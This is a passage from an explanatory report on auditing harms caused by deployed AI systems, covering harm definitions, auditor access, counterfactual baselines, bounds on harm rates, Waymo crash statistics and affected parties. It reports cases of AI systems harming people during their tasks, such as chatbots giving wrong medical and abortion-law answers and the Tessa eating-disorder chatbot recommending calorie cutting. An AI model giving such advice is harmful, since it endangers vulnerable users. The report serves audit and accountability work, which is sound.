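# Auditing real-world harms from deployed AI systems: metrics, affected parties and remediation

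## What it means to audit the harm done by a system in use

Public agencies, employers, clinics and ordinary people now use artificial intelligence (AI) to score benefit claims, rank job applicants, suggest diagnoses and answer questions. Some of these uses leave people worse off. An audit of real-world harm, or harm audit, is a systematic, documented examination of what a system in use has done to people, judged against a stated standard. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on or for people, and the developer is the one that built it. A deployer such as a hospital has often never seen the internal workings of the system it bought.

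The method comes partly from civil-rights research. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces AI audits to studies that social scientists began in the 1960s to find out whether employers and lenders were obeying new civil rights laws. Unlike financial auditors, who are entitled to a company's data, AI auditors mostly work from outside, without the company's consent or help, which causes much of the difficulty.

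### Harm, hazard and incident

Harm is a setback to a person's or group's interests caused by the design, deployment or use of an AI system. Official definitions tend to start from events instead. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. It lists four kinds of harm: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the term includes near misses.

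Suppose a chatbot tells a man to double the dose of his heart medicine. This is an incident if he does so and falls ill, and a hazard if his pharmacist catches the mistake first. Risk combines the probability that such an event will happen with how bad it would be.

People who count hazards often sound as if they were counting harms. Metaxa's group tested chatbots on abortion law and estimated that over 1.3 million pregnant people in the United States could be getting wrong answers at any given time. That is an estimate of how many people are exposed to a hazard. Nobody can tell from the chatbots' replies how many of them acted on a wrong answer or what harm it did them.

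The rest of this report refers often to three harms. Financial loss is money that a person pays, owes or fails to receive because of the system, such as a false debt. Denial of access is the wrongful refusal, delay or withdrawal of something like a benefit, a treatment or a job interview. Psychological injury is damage to a person's mental health, from lasting distress to a suicidal crisis. Perset and Aranda classify financial loss as harm to property and psychological harm as harm to health. They don't list denial of access separately, so it counts only through the right it breaches or the further damage it causes, which is one reason to look for it deliberately. They also allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one, so a wrongful deduction too small for any one claimant to fight may still matter a great deal across a benefit system.

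The OECD's *Name it to tame it* adds that harms differ in scale, in how easy they are to quantify, and in whether they can recur or be reversed. For example, a refund reverses a false debt fairly well but does less to make up for the months of worry the debt caused.

### What makes an examination an audit

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, observes that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to provoke bad behaviour) interchangeably, and then disagree about what the work was meant to achieve. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit more strictly as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. This definition excludes engineers' checks of their own work and studies of fairness in hypothetical models.

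Auditors who do not state their expectations before the results are in are likely to face an argument over which standard to apply. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recalls such a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants, meaning that it wrongly marked more of them as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score carried the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used the same data but judged the tool by different standards.

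A harm audit also examines something different from the audits now under discussion for the largest AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for outside experts to verify what developers of the most capable systems claim about safety and security. They exclude companies that only deploy other people's models, and say these will need separate assessments of particular deployments. A welfare agency that uses a fraud detector it bought belongs with these deployers.

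### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

Developers test systems before release, sometimes at length, but the results may not show what to expect in use. One experiment shows why. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

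The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in what they chose to do. The transcripts partly explain these results. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out symptoms the model needed. In one extreme case, two users described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

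Bean and colleagues then found that the usual tests would not have predicted these problems. In several cases, the models scored above 80% on matching medical exam questions while the people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants and predicted their results only weakly. The three models are now old and the participants were not ill, so the percentages are a poor guide to any current chatbot, but the mismatch between test scores and results in use is more likely to persist.

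Harm depends on the setting as well as the user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on real conversations from four countries in the global South, where doctors are often scarce and a chatbot's advice is more likely to replace professional care than to supplement it. The same advice can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another, so the study scored each answer twice, once in isolation and once in light of the information about the user available to the model. Safety did not improve as the models were upgraded. In Nigeria, about 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependent rather than the user.

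A harm audit also has to consider the institution around the system. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers worked with or without a language model built into the patient record. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better with the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the group without it, and the trial found no significant effect after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. Someone who assessed only the clinicians' records would have predicted a benefit that the trial did not detect in patients. The abstract calls the tool safe, but a harm audit should rely on the discussion, which concedes that the trial was too small to detect rare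 severe harms. Simulations suggested that detecting even modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Systems also change after release. Vadlamani and colleagues list shifting data, users who adapt to the system's outputs, and unplanned uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that a chatbot that remembers its user has no single behavior to test, and that some harms emerge only over long personal use, so an auditor with a fresh account will never encounter them. This position paper does not measure such harms, but its argument is hard to dismiss, particularly for psychological injury.

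The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evaluation gap, citing error-prone models whose benchmark scores matched those of more reliable ones. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) attributes this gap to the design of the tests, which measure the model without accounting for who uses it, for what purpose and under whose oversight.

Early testing is still necessary, because nobody should wait for deaths to learn of a rare and catastrophic fault. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an audit prospective if it covers a system before deployment or situations that have not yet arisen, and retrospective if it covers past behavior. Prospective tests estimate risk, but only a retrospective audit can establish how many people a system has harmed.

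### Who audits, and what they can reach

A first-party auditor works for the audited organisation, a second-party auditor is someone it hires, and a third-party auditor has no contract with it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes the same distinctions, but many writers do not. Under these definitions, a consultancy that a developer pays to examine its product is a second-party auditor. Cen and Alur would call it "external", Birhane and colleagues would call it "internal", and it could well count as a third party under the older convention described in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022). A reader who meets the phrase "independent third-party audit" should therefore find out who paid for the audit. It also matters which organisation is being audited, because a consultancy working for a hospital may have no tie to the developer of the hospital's software.

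Auditors with the same label can have different access. A regulator and a journalist are both third parties, but the regulator may be able to demand documents, while the journalist has only a public login. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can obtain, and four levels of access are worth distinguishing.

Auditors with black-box access can only submit inputs and record the outputs. Metaxa's group used this method to test chatbots on abortion law. The chatbots' answers were right about 78% of the time on average across the United States, but accuracy was 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota. The errors clustered in the states with the tightest restrictions.

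Grey-box access means access to internal records, including logs, the standing instructions given to the model, and traces of the actions it took. A deployer usually holds these records even when the model belongs to someone else. Such records let the Kenyan investigators see whether clinicians followed the model's advice, which tests of its outputs could not have revealed. Reviewers rated 918 of 1,000 high-severity alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice in full in only 195 cases.

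White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its intermediate computations. Cen and Alur compare auditing outputs alone to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect every part. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) mentions using this access to check whether further training would remove a chatbot's safeguards. White-box access helps explain a fault or predict the next one, but it is probably the least useful level of access for counting past harms.

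The fourth level is the organisation's documents and staff. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls access to the documents, including code, data and internal test results, outside-the-box access. Brundage and colleagues add governance records and interviews. Internal material can contain evidence of harm, as it did at Facebook. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. A whistleblower made this public in 2021.

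Cen and Alur argue that outputs-only access is the minimum for a meaningful audit because it yields evidence about the particular system people encounter, whereas the same training data or design can produce models that behave differently. That seems right, but they also say that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, and Cha's point about memory casts doubt on this. Another limit is that all four levels give access to a system and its owners, while the evidence of harm is often elsewhere, in bank statements, medical notes and the recollections of people who may not know that an AI system was involved.

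### From cause to enforcement

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: discovering what harms to look for, identifying the standard, analysing performance, and communicating the result. An audit meant to lead to repair has to go beyond these stages. One example would be an audit of a welfare agency's fraud detector that has flagged claimants and stopped their payments.

Auditors of a detector used to stop payments must show that it led to the stoppages, rather than a clerk or an older rule. They must identify who was harmed, including children who don't appear in the case file, and gather evidence that will hold up if the agency challenges it. They need the rate of wrongful stoppages as well as the count, because 300 is 30% of 1,000 decisions but only 0.3% of 100,000. A list of complaints or a public incident database supplies only the count. Auditors must also judge severity,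 since one family may wait a week for its money while another loses its home. The audit must lead to a remedy, such as restored payments, compensation or a corrected system, and somebody must be able to enforce that remedy if the agency declines to provide it.

A gap at any of these steps weakens the rest. The agency owes nobody anything unless the audit shows that the system caused the harm, and it can dismiss the cases as anecdotes if the audit doesn't establish how often the harm occurs. Birhane and colleagues report that academic auditors have mostly analysed performance and have seldom worked on discovering harms or pressing for a response.

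Auditors can rarely complete the last links themselves. Diakopoulos argues that audits produce information which others must understand, use and apply, and that the information doesn't guarantee any result. Those others may be a court, a regulator, a legislature or a citizens' group. In an early case, rivals of American Airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from search results in SABRE, the booking system American had built, and they compiled the data. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, and the airline's president replied, in effect, that the system naturally favoured its owner. The Board eventually banned the practice, which the rivals had no power to do themselves.

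Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset of audits led to results such as a recall, a redesign or a ban. Companies can ignore an audit's findings or use them in advertising. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm that boasted of perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties organisation's test method while it faced legal action over how it had collected images of faces. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that create only an impression of accountability.

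Auditors do more than supply facts. Birhane and colleagues found that audits had more effect when they named a specific target and made specific demands, both of which the auditor chooses. Some auditors also have enforcement powers. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which examines documents, runs tests and interviews staff, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. An auditor's independence and funding also affect what happens to a finding. But some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance, build up so gradually that Birhane and colleagues doubt any audit can deal with them. They would oppose those harms with moral and rights-based arguments instead.

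## Deciding whether the system caused the harm

When a welfare agency's fraud detector stops a family's payments, the agency may accept all the auditors' facts but still deny that the detector caused harm. It may argue that its clerks made mistakes too and would have stopped the same payments. Whether that argument holds depends on what the auditors compare the family's situation with.

### The choice of baseline

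According to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), the most widely accepted account of harm is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody taken it. The auditor chooses what to put in place of the action as the baseline for this comparison, usually from several candidates.

If the fraud detector stops a mother's benefit by mistake, whether it harmed her depends on the alternative it is compared with. With no fraud checks at all, the agency would have paid her, so the detector harmed her. Compared with the former process, it may not have harmed her, if the clerks followed a rule that would also have stopped her benefit. But if the agency could have telephoned claimants before stopping their payments, the detector may count as harmful again, because she would have kept her money under that better process.

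*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a similar, hypothetical dispute in a hospital. An AI system reads brain scans more accurately than people do, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family points out that a human reader would probably have caught it. The hospital answers that using the system is the best policy overall, so the fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. The two sides can agree on all the medical facts and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient, because they compare the death with different alternatives.

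Richens and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to whoever is asking, though their examples suggest that duties matter. If guidelines require a treatment and the doctor gives none, the natural baseline is giving the treatment. If a passing stranger does not help, the natural baseline is doing nothing. A welfare agency has a duty to pay people what the law entitles them to. That duty counts against using the agency's own error-prone clerks as the only baseline. The clerks are the right comparison for deciding whether to return to the old process, but a poor one for deciding what the agency owes the mother.

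### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turn the comparison into a formula for the harm that an action did to one person:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

- a is the action taken, and ā is the default action, which serves as the baseline.
- x is the context, meaning relevant facts that the action could not affect, such as the person's medical history.
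- y is the outcome that occurred. Y(ā) is the outcome that would have occurred under the default action, and y′ is one value it might have taken.
- U is utility, a number for how good a result is for the person.
- M is a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what. P is the probability of y′ under that model, given what actually happened.
- Σ means adding up over every possible y′. (The paper writes an integral, which also covers outcomes on a continuous scale.)
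- max{0, …} replaces any negative difference with zero, so an alternative that would have been worse for the person doesn't offset one that would have been better.

In their medical example, a disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

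Let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. A patient who dies on treatment 1 did not respond to it, so she would also have died without treatment, and the harm h is 0. A patient who dies on treatment 2 dies of the allergy. The paper assumes the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to survive the disease, so she would have had a 50% chance of living without treatment, and h is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Since 20% of patients on treatment 2 die this way, its average harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or ten patients in 100.

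| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Net lives saved | 30 | 30 |

The last row illustrates the paper's general result that the average gain from an action equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Someone who reports only the net figure, harm minus harm avoided, cannot tell the treatments apart, although Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer the first. They suggest giving harm extra weight when choosing between actions. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, they found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

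However, the figure of ten deaths depends on the model as much as on the data. With the same survival rates, treatment 2 would harm nobody if the allergy struck only patients whom the disease would have killed anyway, and 20 in 100 if it struck only those who would have survived.

### When something else would have done it anyway

A plain comparison with the baseline misses harm the system caused if something else would have caused the same harm anyway. Suppose the detector stops the mother's payment on Monday, and a clerk would otherwise have stopped it on Tuesday for the same bad reason. She would have lost the money even without the detector, so by this comparison the detector did not harm her. Philosophers call this preemption. Beckers and colleagues borrow an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack clearly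 caused his death, even though he would have died without it.

They propose a different definition to deal with such cases, replacing the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms a person if she ends up below the default and if taking that action instead of some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, the auditor changes the action and may hold other facts as they actually were. Here, the clerk did not stop the payment. If the auditor holds that fact fixed and removes the detector, the mother gets her money, so the detector caused the loss.

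Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict using a version of their formula that leaves out chosen side effects of the action. Here an auditor would leave out the detector's effect on what the clerk did. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to leave out gives the analyst too much freedom to tailor the result.

Richens and colleagues object that this test finds harm too easily. They imagine a soldier drowning in a river while his officer watches. If the officer swims out, one enemy sniper will shoot the soldier, and if he stays on the bank, another will. He stays, and the soldier dies. The test holds fixed the fact that the sniper who would have shot during a rescue never fired. Under that assumption a rescue would have worked, so by this test the officer is to blame for a death he could not have prevented.

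In a second counterexample, closer to welfare payments, a thief takes a man's money and a colleague who pities the man gives him the same amount. If the default is the money he started with, the theft didn't harm him, because he ends up with no less. The same reasoning would clear an agency that wrongly stopped someone's payments whenever a charity replaced them, which can't be right.

The two camps also measure harm differently in the medical example. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) take a cure as the default and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills, whether or not the disease would have killed them later. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die on it and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. They argue that if the default were no treatment, a hospital could avoid all harm by treating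 nobody. Richens and colleagues answer that doctors would ordinarily call treatment 1 less effective for the 16%, not harmful to them.

The finding also depends heavily on which alternative actions the auditor considers. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that comes upon a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer gave the car only two options, hitting the fence or having a worse collision, so it can argue that injuring Bob was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved. The manufacturer left that option out because it assumes that drivers need ten seconds to react. An auditor who accepts the deployer's list of options therefore accepts much of its argument that the harm was justified.

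Under either definition, auditors still have to choose a default and defend it. It seems best to count both the people whose loss the system caused and how many of them would have suffered the same loss anyway. The first count matters most for repair, while the second matters more for deciding whether to keep the system. An agency that publishes only the difference between the two hides how many people the system harmed.

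### What an average hides

An agency will more often publish an average. Suppose it decides 80% of cases correctly without the system and 82% with it. The system could still have made anywhere from 0 to 18% of people worse off.

Suppose 100 people fall into four groups. B is the number whose cases the agency gets right both with and without the system. H is the number whose cases it gets right only without the system, so these are the people the system harms. G is the number whose cases it gets right only with the system, and N is the number whose cases it gets wrong either way.

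1. Without the system the agency gets B + H = 80 cases right.
2. With the system it gets B + G = 82 right. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives G = H + 2, so the people who gain always outnumber those harmed by two.
3. With the system it gets H + N = 18 wrong. N cannot be negative, so H is at most 18.
4. H cannot be negative either, so it is at least 0.

Both extremes fit the published figures exactly:

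| Per 100 people | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways (B) | 80 | 62 |
| Right only without the system (H) | 0 | 18 |
| Right only with the system (G) | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong both ways (N) | 18 | 0 |

If the success rate is p without the system and q with it, the share harmed is at least the larger of 0 and p − q, and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. A bigger sample does not narrow this range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that even a randomised trial shows only the outcomes in each group, not how the same person would have fared both with and without the system. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) proves that, absent further assumptions, the range stays the same if people's outcomes are partly a matter of chance.

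Information about the people affected can narrow the range of possible harm rates. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) calculates bounds within subgroups and combines them. Suppose half of the claimants are renters, whose success rate fell from 90% to 70%, and half are homeowners, whose rate rose from 70% to 94%. The overall rate rose from 80% to 82%, but the system must have made at least 20% of the renters, or 10% of all claimants, worse off. Auditors also know to look for them among the renters.

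A single claimant who received a wrong decision wants to know whether the agency would have decided correctly without the system. Watson and Beckers call the chance that it would have the "probability of necessity". With error rates of 20% before the system and 18% after, that chance could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the averages don't help her. Had errors risen from 10% to 25%, at least 15 of every 25 people with a wrong decision would have received a correct one under the old process, so her chance would be at least 60%.

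Counting the people harmed can produce a circular ranking when there are more than two options. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with three ways of handling tuberculosis. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. An agency comparing its old process, its current system and a possible replacement two at a time could get the same circular result. Sawant and Stensrud would rank options by average utility, which cannot produce a circle. That is sensible for choosing a system, provided nobody treats the average as proof that few people were made worse off.

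### Estimating the effect in practice

All of these calculations depend on a reliable estimate of what would have happened without the system. Each method of estimating this has a baseline built in, so choosing a study design partly settles the earlier argument about which baseline to use.

In a randomised rollout, the deployer randomly chooses which cases, staff or offices get the system. This makes the groups alike on average, so any difference beyond chance is the system's effect compared with whatever the control group had. The method fails if the groups influence each other, for instance if staff with the system pass its advice to colleagues without it. The Kenyan clinic trial of a language model was an experiment of this type. The failure rate was 2.2% with the model and 2.0% without it. Taken at face value, these rates mean that between 0.2% and 2.2% of patients had a failure they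 would have avoided without the model. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the lower figure could well be zero. The upper figure is still possible if the model helped about as many patients as it harmed.

An agency that wants the system in every office can switch offices over month by month, ideally in random order. Each month, auditors compare the offices that have the system with those still waiting for it. They have to assume that the waiting offices show how the others would have fared without the system. That assumption is doubtful if managers sent the system first to the offices with the worst backlogs.

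Auditors who arrive after the damage can rarely assign people at random, but many systems accidentally create something close to random assignment. Suppose the fraud detector gives each claimant a score and stops payments at 70. Claimants who scored 69 and 70 are probably very similar. If 6% of those just below the cutoff lose their homes within a year and 9% of those just above it do, the stoppage probably caused the three-point difference. This comparison assumes that nothing else changes at 70 and that nobody can manipulate a score to move it across the cutoff. The result applies only to people near the cutoff and may not hold for a claimant who scored 95. It also measures only the effect of stopping a payment, not the effect of replacing the clerks.

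A before-and-after series uses the former process as its baseline and is usually the easiest design to carry out. If wrongful stoppages ran at about 40 a month for two years and jumped to 70 when the agency switched the detector on, the estimate is 30 extra a month, assuming the old level would have continued. This design is also usually the easiest for an agency to dispute, because a change in benefit law or better record-keeping could produce the same jump. A neighbouring region that kept its clerks offers a check. If wrongful stoppages there rose by 10 a month over the same period, the estimate falls to 20.

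### Waymo and the human driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses human drivers as its baseline. By the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, gives the difference as 841 crashes. (The headline says 841 injuries, which would be a different count.)

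Together, the two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,025 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185. The 185 crashes happened, but the 1,025 is an estimate, and the number of crashes avoided depends on it. If the estimate were 20% too high, the true figure would be about 855 and the number avoided would fall from 841 to about 670, though Waymo's cars would still have 78% fewer injury crashes. The estimate would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate the advantage. The exact number of crashes avoided is therefore much easier to dispute than the conclusion that Waymo's cars had fewer.

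Outside researchers also found an advantage for Waymo, but a smaller one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. This is consistent with the 82% figure, which covers only crashes with injuries. For serious crashes, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

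The crash reduction also varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's figures as 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. If Waymo shifted some of its driving from Phoenix to San Francisco, its overall advantage would tend to shrink even if its cars drove as well as before in each city.

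Critics can dispute both the crash data and the choice of drivers used for comparison. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are easy to get for human drivers and much harder to sort through for driverless cars. Ordinary drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober professional in a new car with automatic braking would be a harder standard, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. A regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis may reasonably compare them with ordinary drivers, since those are largely the drivers they replace, but a city choosing between robotaxis and more buses should compare robotaxis with buses.

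Even if the figure of 841 is correct, it is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many of the roughly 185 crashes would not have happened with a human driver. That could be none of them or all of them. The figure also doesn't determine what Waymo owes a cyclist whom one of its cars injures.

### When the system is only part of the cause

Many systems only give a score or a piece of advice, which a person then acts on. Deployers of these systems tend to say that the person made the decision.

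Suppose auditors find 100 wrongful stoppages at an agency where a caseworker must approve each one. A correct detector would have prevented all 100, and careful caseworkers would have prevented the 70 in which the file revealed the mistake. These figures add up to more than 100 because either repair would have prevented those 70. It is more useful to report how many cases each repair would have prevented than to divide the blame into percentages that sum to 100, which would hide this overlap.

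In other cases, either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm. For example, a detector might wrongly flag a claimant whose payment an outdated income rule would have stopped the same day anyway. Fixing only one failure would not have helped her, so neither counts as a cause under a simple test that removes one failure at a time. Under the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use, the two together are the cause and each is part of it. The agency was responsible for both, so it can hardly use one to excuse the other.

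A system can also shape a decision by limiting what a person may choose. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and require the expert to pick from it. If the shortlist leaves out the right answer, a doctor who would have been right without the system is forced into an error, even though the doctor makes the final choice.

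When an AI system limits an expert to a shortlist of answers, the baseline is the expert working unaided, which past records can supply. Suppose doctors got 800 of 1,000 old cases right, and the shortlist would have omitted the correct answer in 30 of those 800. If shortening the list never makes a doctor miss an answer that is still on it, the harm is 3%. Nobody can check that assumption, because it concerns what the same doctor would have done in two different situations. Experiments can test a weaker assumption, that shortening the list in this way does not lower doctors' success rate on a given kind of case, but it gives only a range for the harm. The lower end is still 3%, and the upper end adds every case that the doctor got wrong although the shortlist contained the answer, so 150 such cases would raise it to 18%. Straitouri and colleagues tested their method on real human predictions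 from two studies and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

When the person is free to ignore the system, auditors need evidence that the advice changed what happened. The Kenyan clinicians seldom followed the model's advice in full, so bad advice did not necessarily cause the bad outcome that followed it. In a benefits office, useful evidence includes whether the caseworker opened the file, how many seconds passed between flag and approval, and what the same caseworker decided in similar cases with no flag. The timestamps alone may show whether the caseworker reviewed the cases. One who approves forty stoppages in ten minutes has not, so the stoppages in effect followed automatically from the detector's flags. The records are less orderly when a chatbot has talked to someone in distress for months, and courts apply their own tests of causation.

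## Who counts as affected and how their harms are weighed

Auditors who can test whether a fraud detector caused a loss still have to decide whose losses to look for. An affected party is anyone whose interests the system sets back, whether or not they use it or know it exists. If the detector stops a mother's payments, for example, her children are also affected because they lose the same money.

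### From users to whole groups

Users operate the system, like someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in her breast. Decision subjects are the people a system helps make decisions about, such as benefit claimants and job applicants. At a welfare agency, the users are the caseworkers, so a survey of users could miss every claimant.

Bystanders neither use the system nor are the subject of its decisions. A cyclist hit by a driverless taxi is a bystander, and so is a woman whose former boyfriend uses an image generator to make fake nude pictures of her. A decision about one person can also harm their family. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm, includes the families and dependants of job applicants among the people a hiring system affects, since a rejection can hurt them financially or emotionally.

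Workers who label or moderate data can be harmed before anyone uses the system, because developers pay people to mark violent or abusive material to train models to recognise it. Think Global Health's *Data Workers and the Mental Toll of Cleaning the Internet* describes a survey of 134 content moderators from 12 African countries. More than half had moderate to severe mental distress, and about 78% of those who had worked for Meta reported psychological distress. These figures do not show how much of the distress the job caused. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared American moderators with people in technical support and data labelling, but it did not assess anyone before they started the work, and it does not conclude that moderation causes mental health problems.

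Some harms fall on a group as a whole. For example, an image generator that copies an Indigenous people's sacred designs may harm that people even if no single member can show a loss. In a guide to companies' human rights responsibilities, the United Nations notes that Indigenous peoples have collective as well as individual rights.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) raises the question of whether everyone is a stakeholder in a system open to the public. A harm audit can use a narrower definition, because it looks for people the system has harmed. But losses can spread. If a benefit system wrongly cuts a mother's payments, she may miss her rent, and her landlord may then miss a mortgage payment. Auditors have to stop tracing losses at some point, and should state where they stopped and why. Stopping at the household seems reasonable for a benefit system, provided nobody concludes that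 everyone outside the household was unharmed.

### Who drops out of view

Developers often know that their systems affect people they have never consulted. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people in its development. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved members of the public. Developers who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. The outsiders whom developers involved most were typical users and subject experts, so an auditor who starts from the developer's contacts will probably meet the same people.

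Complaints also miss many affected people. A rejected job applicant may not know that software ranked her 400th, in which case she can't complain about it. Other people know about a system and stay away, so they don't appear in records of refusals. Suppose a welfare agency received 12,000 applications in the year before it installed a fraud detector and 10,500 in the year after. In a neighbouring region of the same size with no detector, applications fell from 12,000 to 11,500. The detector seems to have deterred about 1,000 people. If 80% of applicants are normally entitled to the benefit, as many as 800 eligible people may have gone without it, though the number would be lower if the detector mostly deterred fraudsters.

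Surveys of current staff also miss people who have left. In the African survey, former moderators were more distressed than current ones, so an auditor who interviewed only current moderators would probably have underestimated the harm.

Auditors can find many of these people by starting with the system's decisions instead of complaints. The detector's log should contain every claimant it flagged, including those who never objected, and household records may link claimants to their children. Contracts show which firms labelled the data. Advice centres, unions and tenants' groups meet people who have given up on the agency, and those people often know others affected. Some people, such as moderators bound by non-disclosure agreements, have good reason to stay hidden, so auditors need a way to take evidence without recording names.

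### The ethical matrix

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded the auditing firm O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). According to *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023), the firm's audits start with the question "For whom could this fail?" To answer it, the firm draws up an ethical matrix, a table with a row for each stakeholder group and a column for each concern.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* sketches such a matrix for Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American non-profit. Nearly 70,000 people used the association's helpline in 2022. In May 2023 the association closed it and laid off the five paid employees who staffed it, intending Tessa as the replacement. The association took Tessa down that same month, after screenshots showed it giving diet advice, including a recommendation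 to cut calories. The matrix would have taken shape in four steps:

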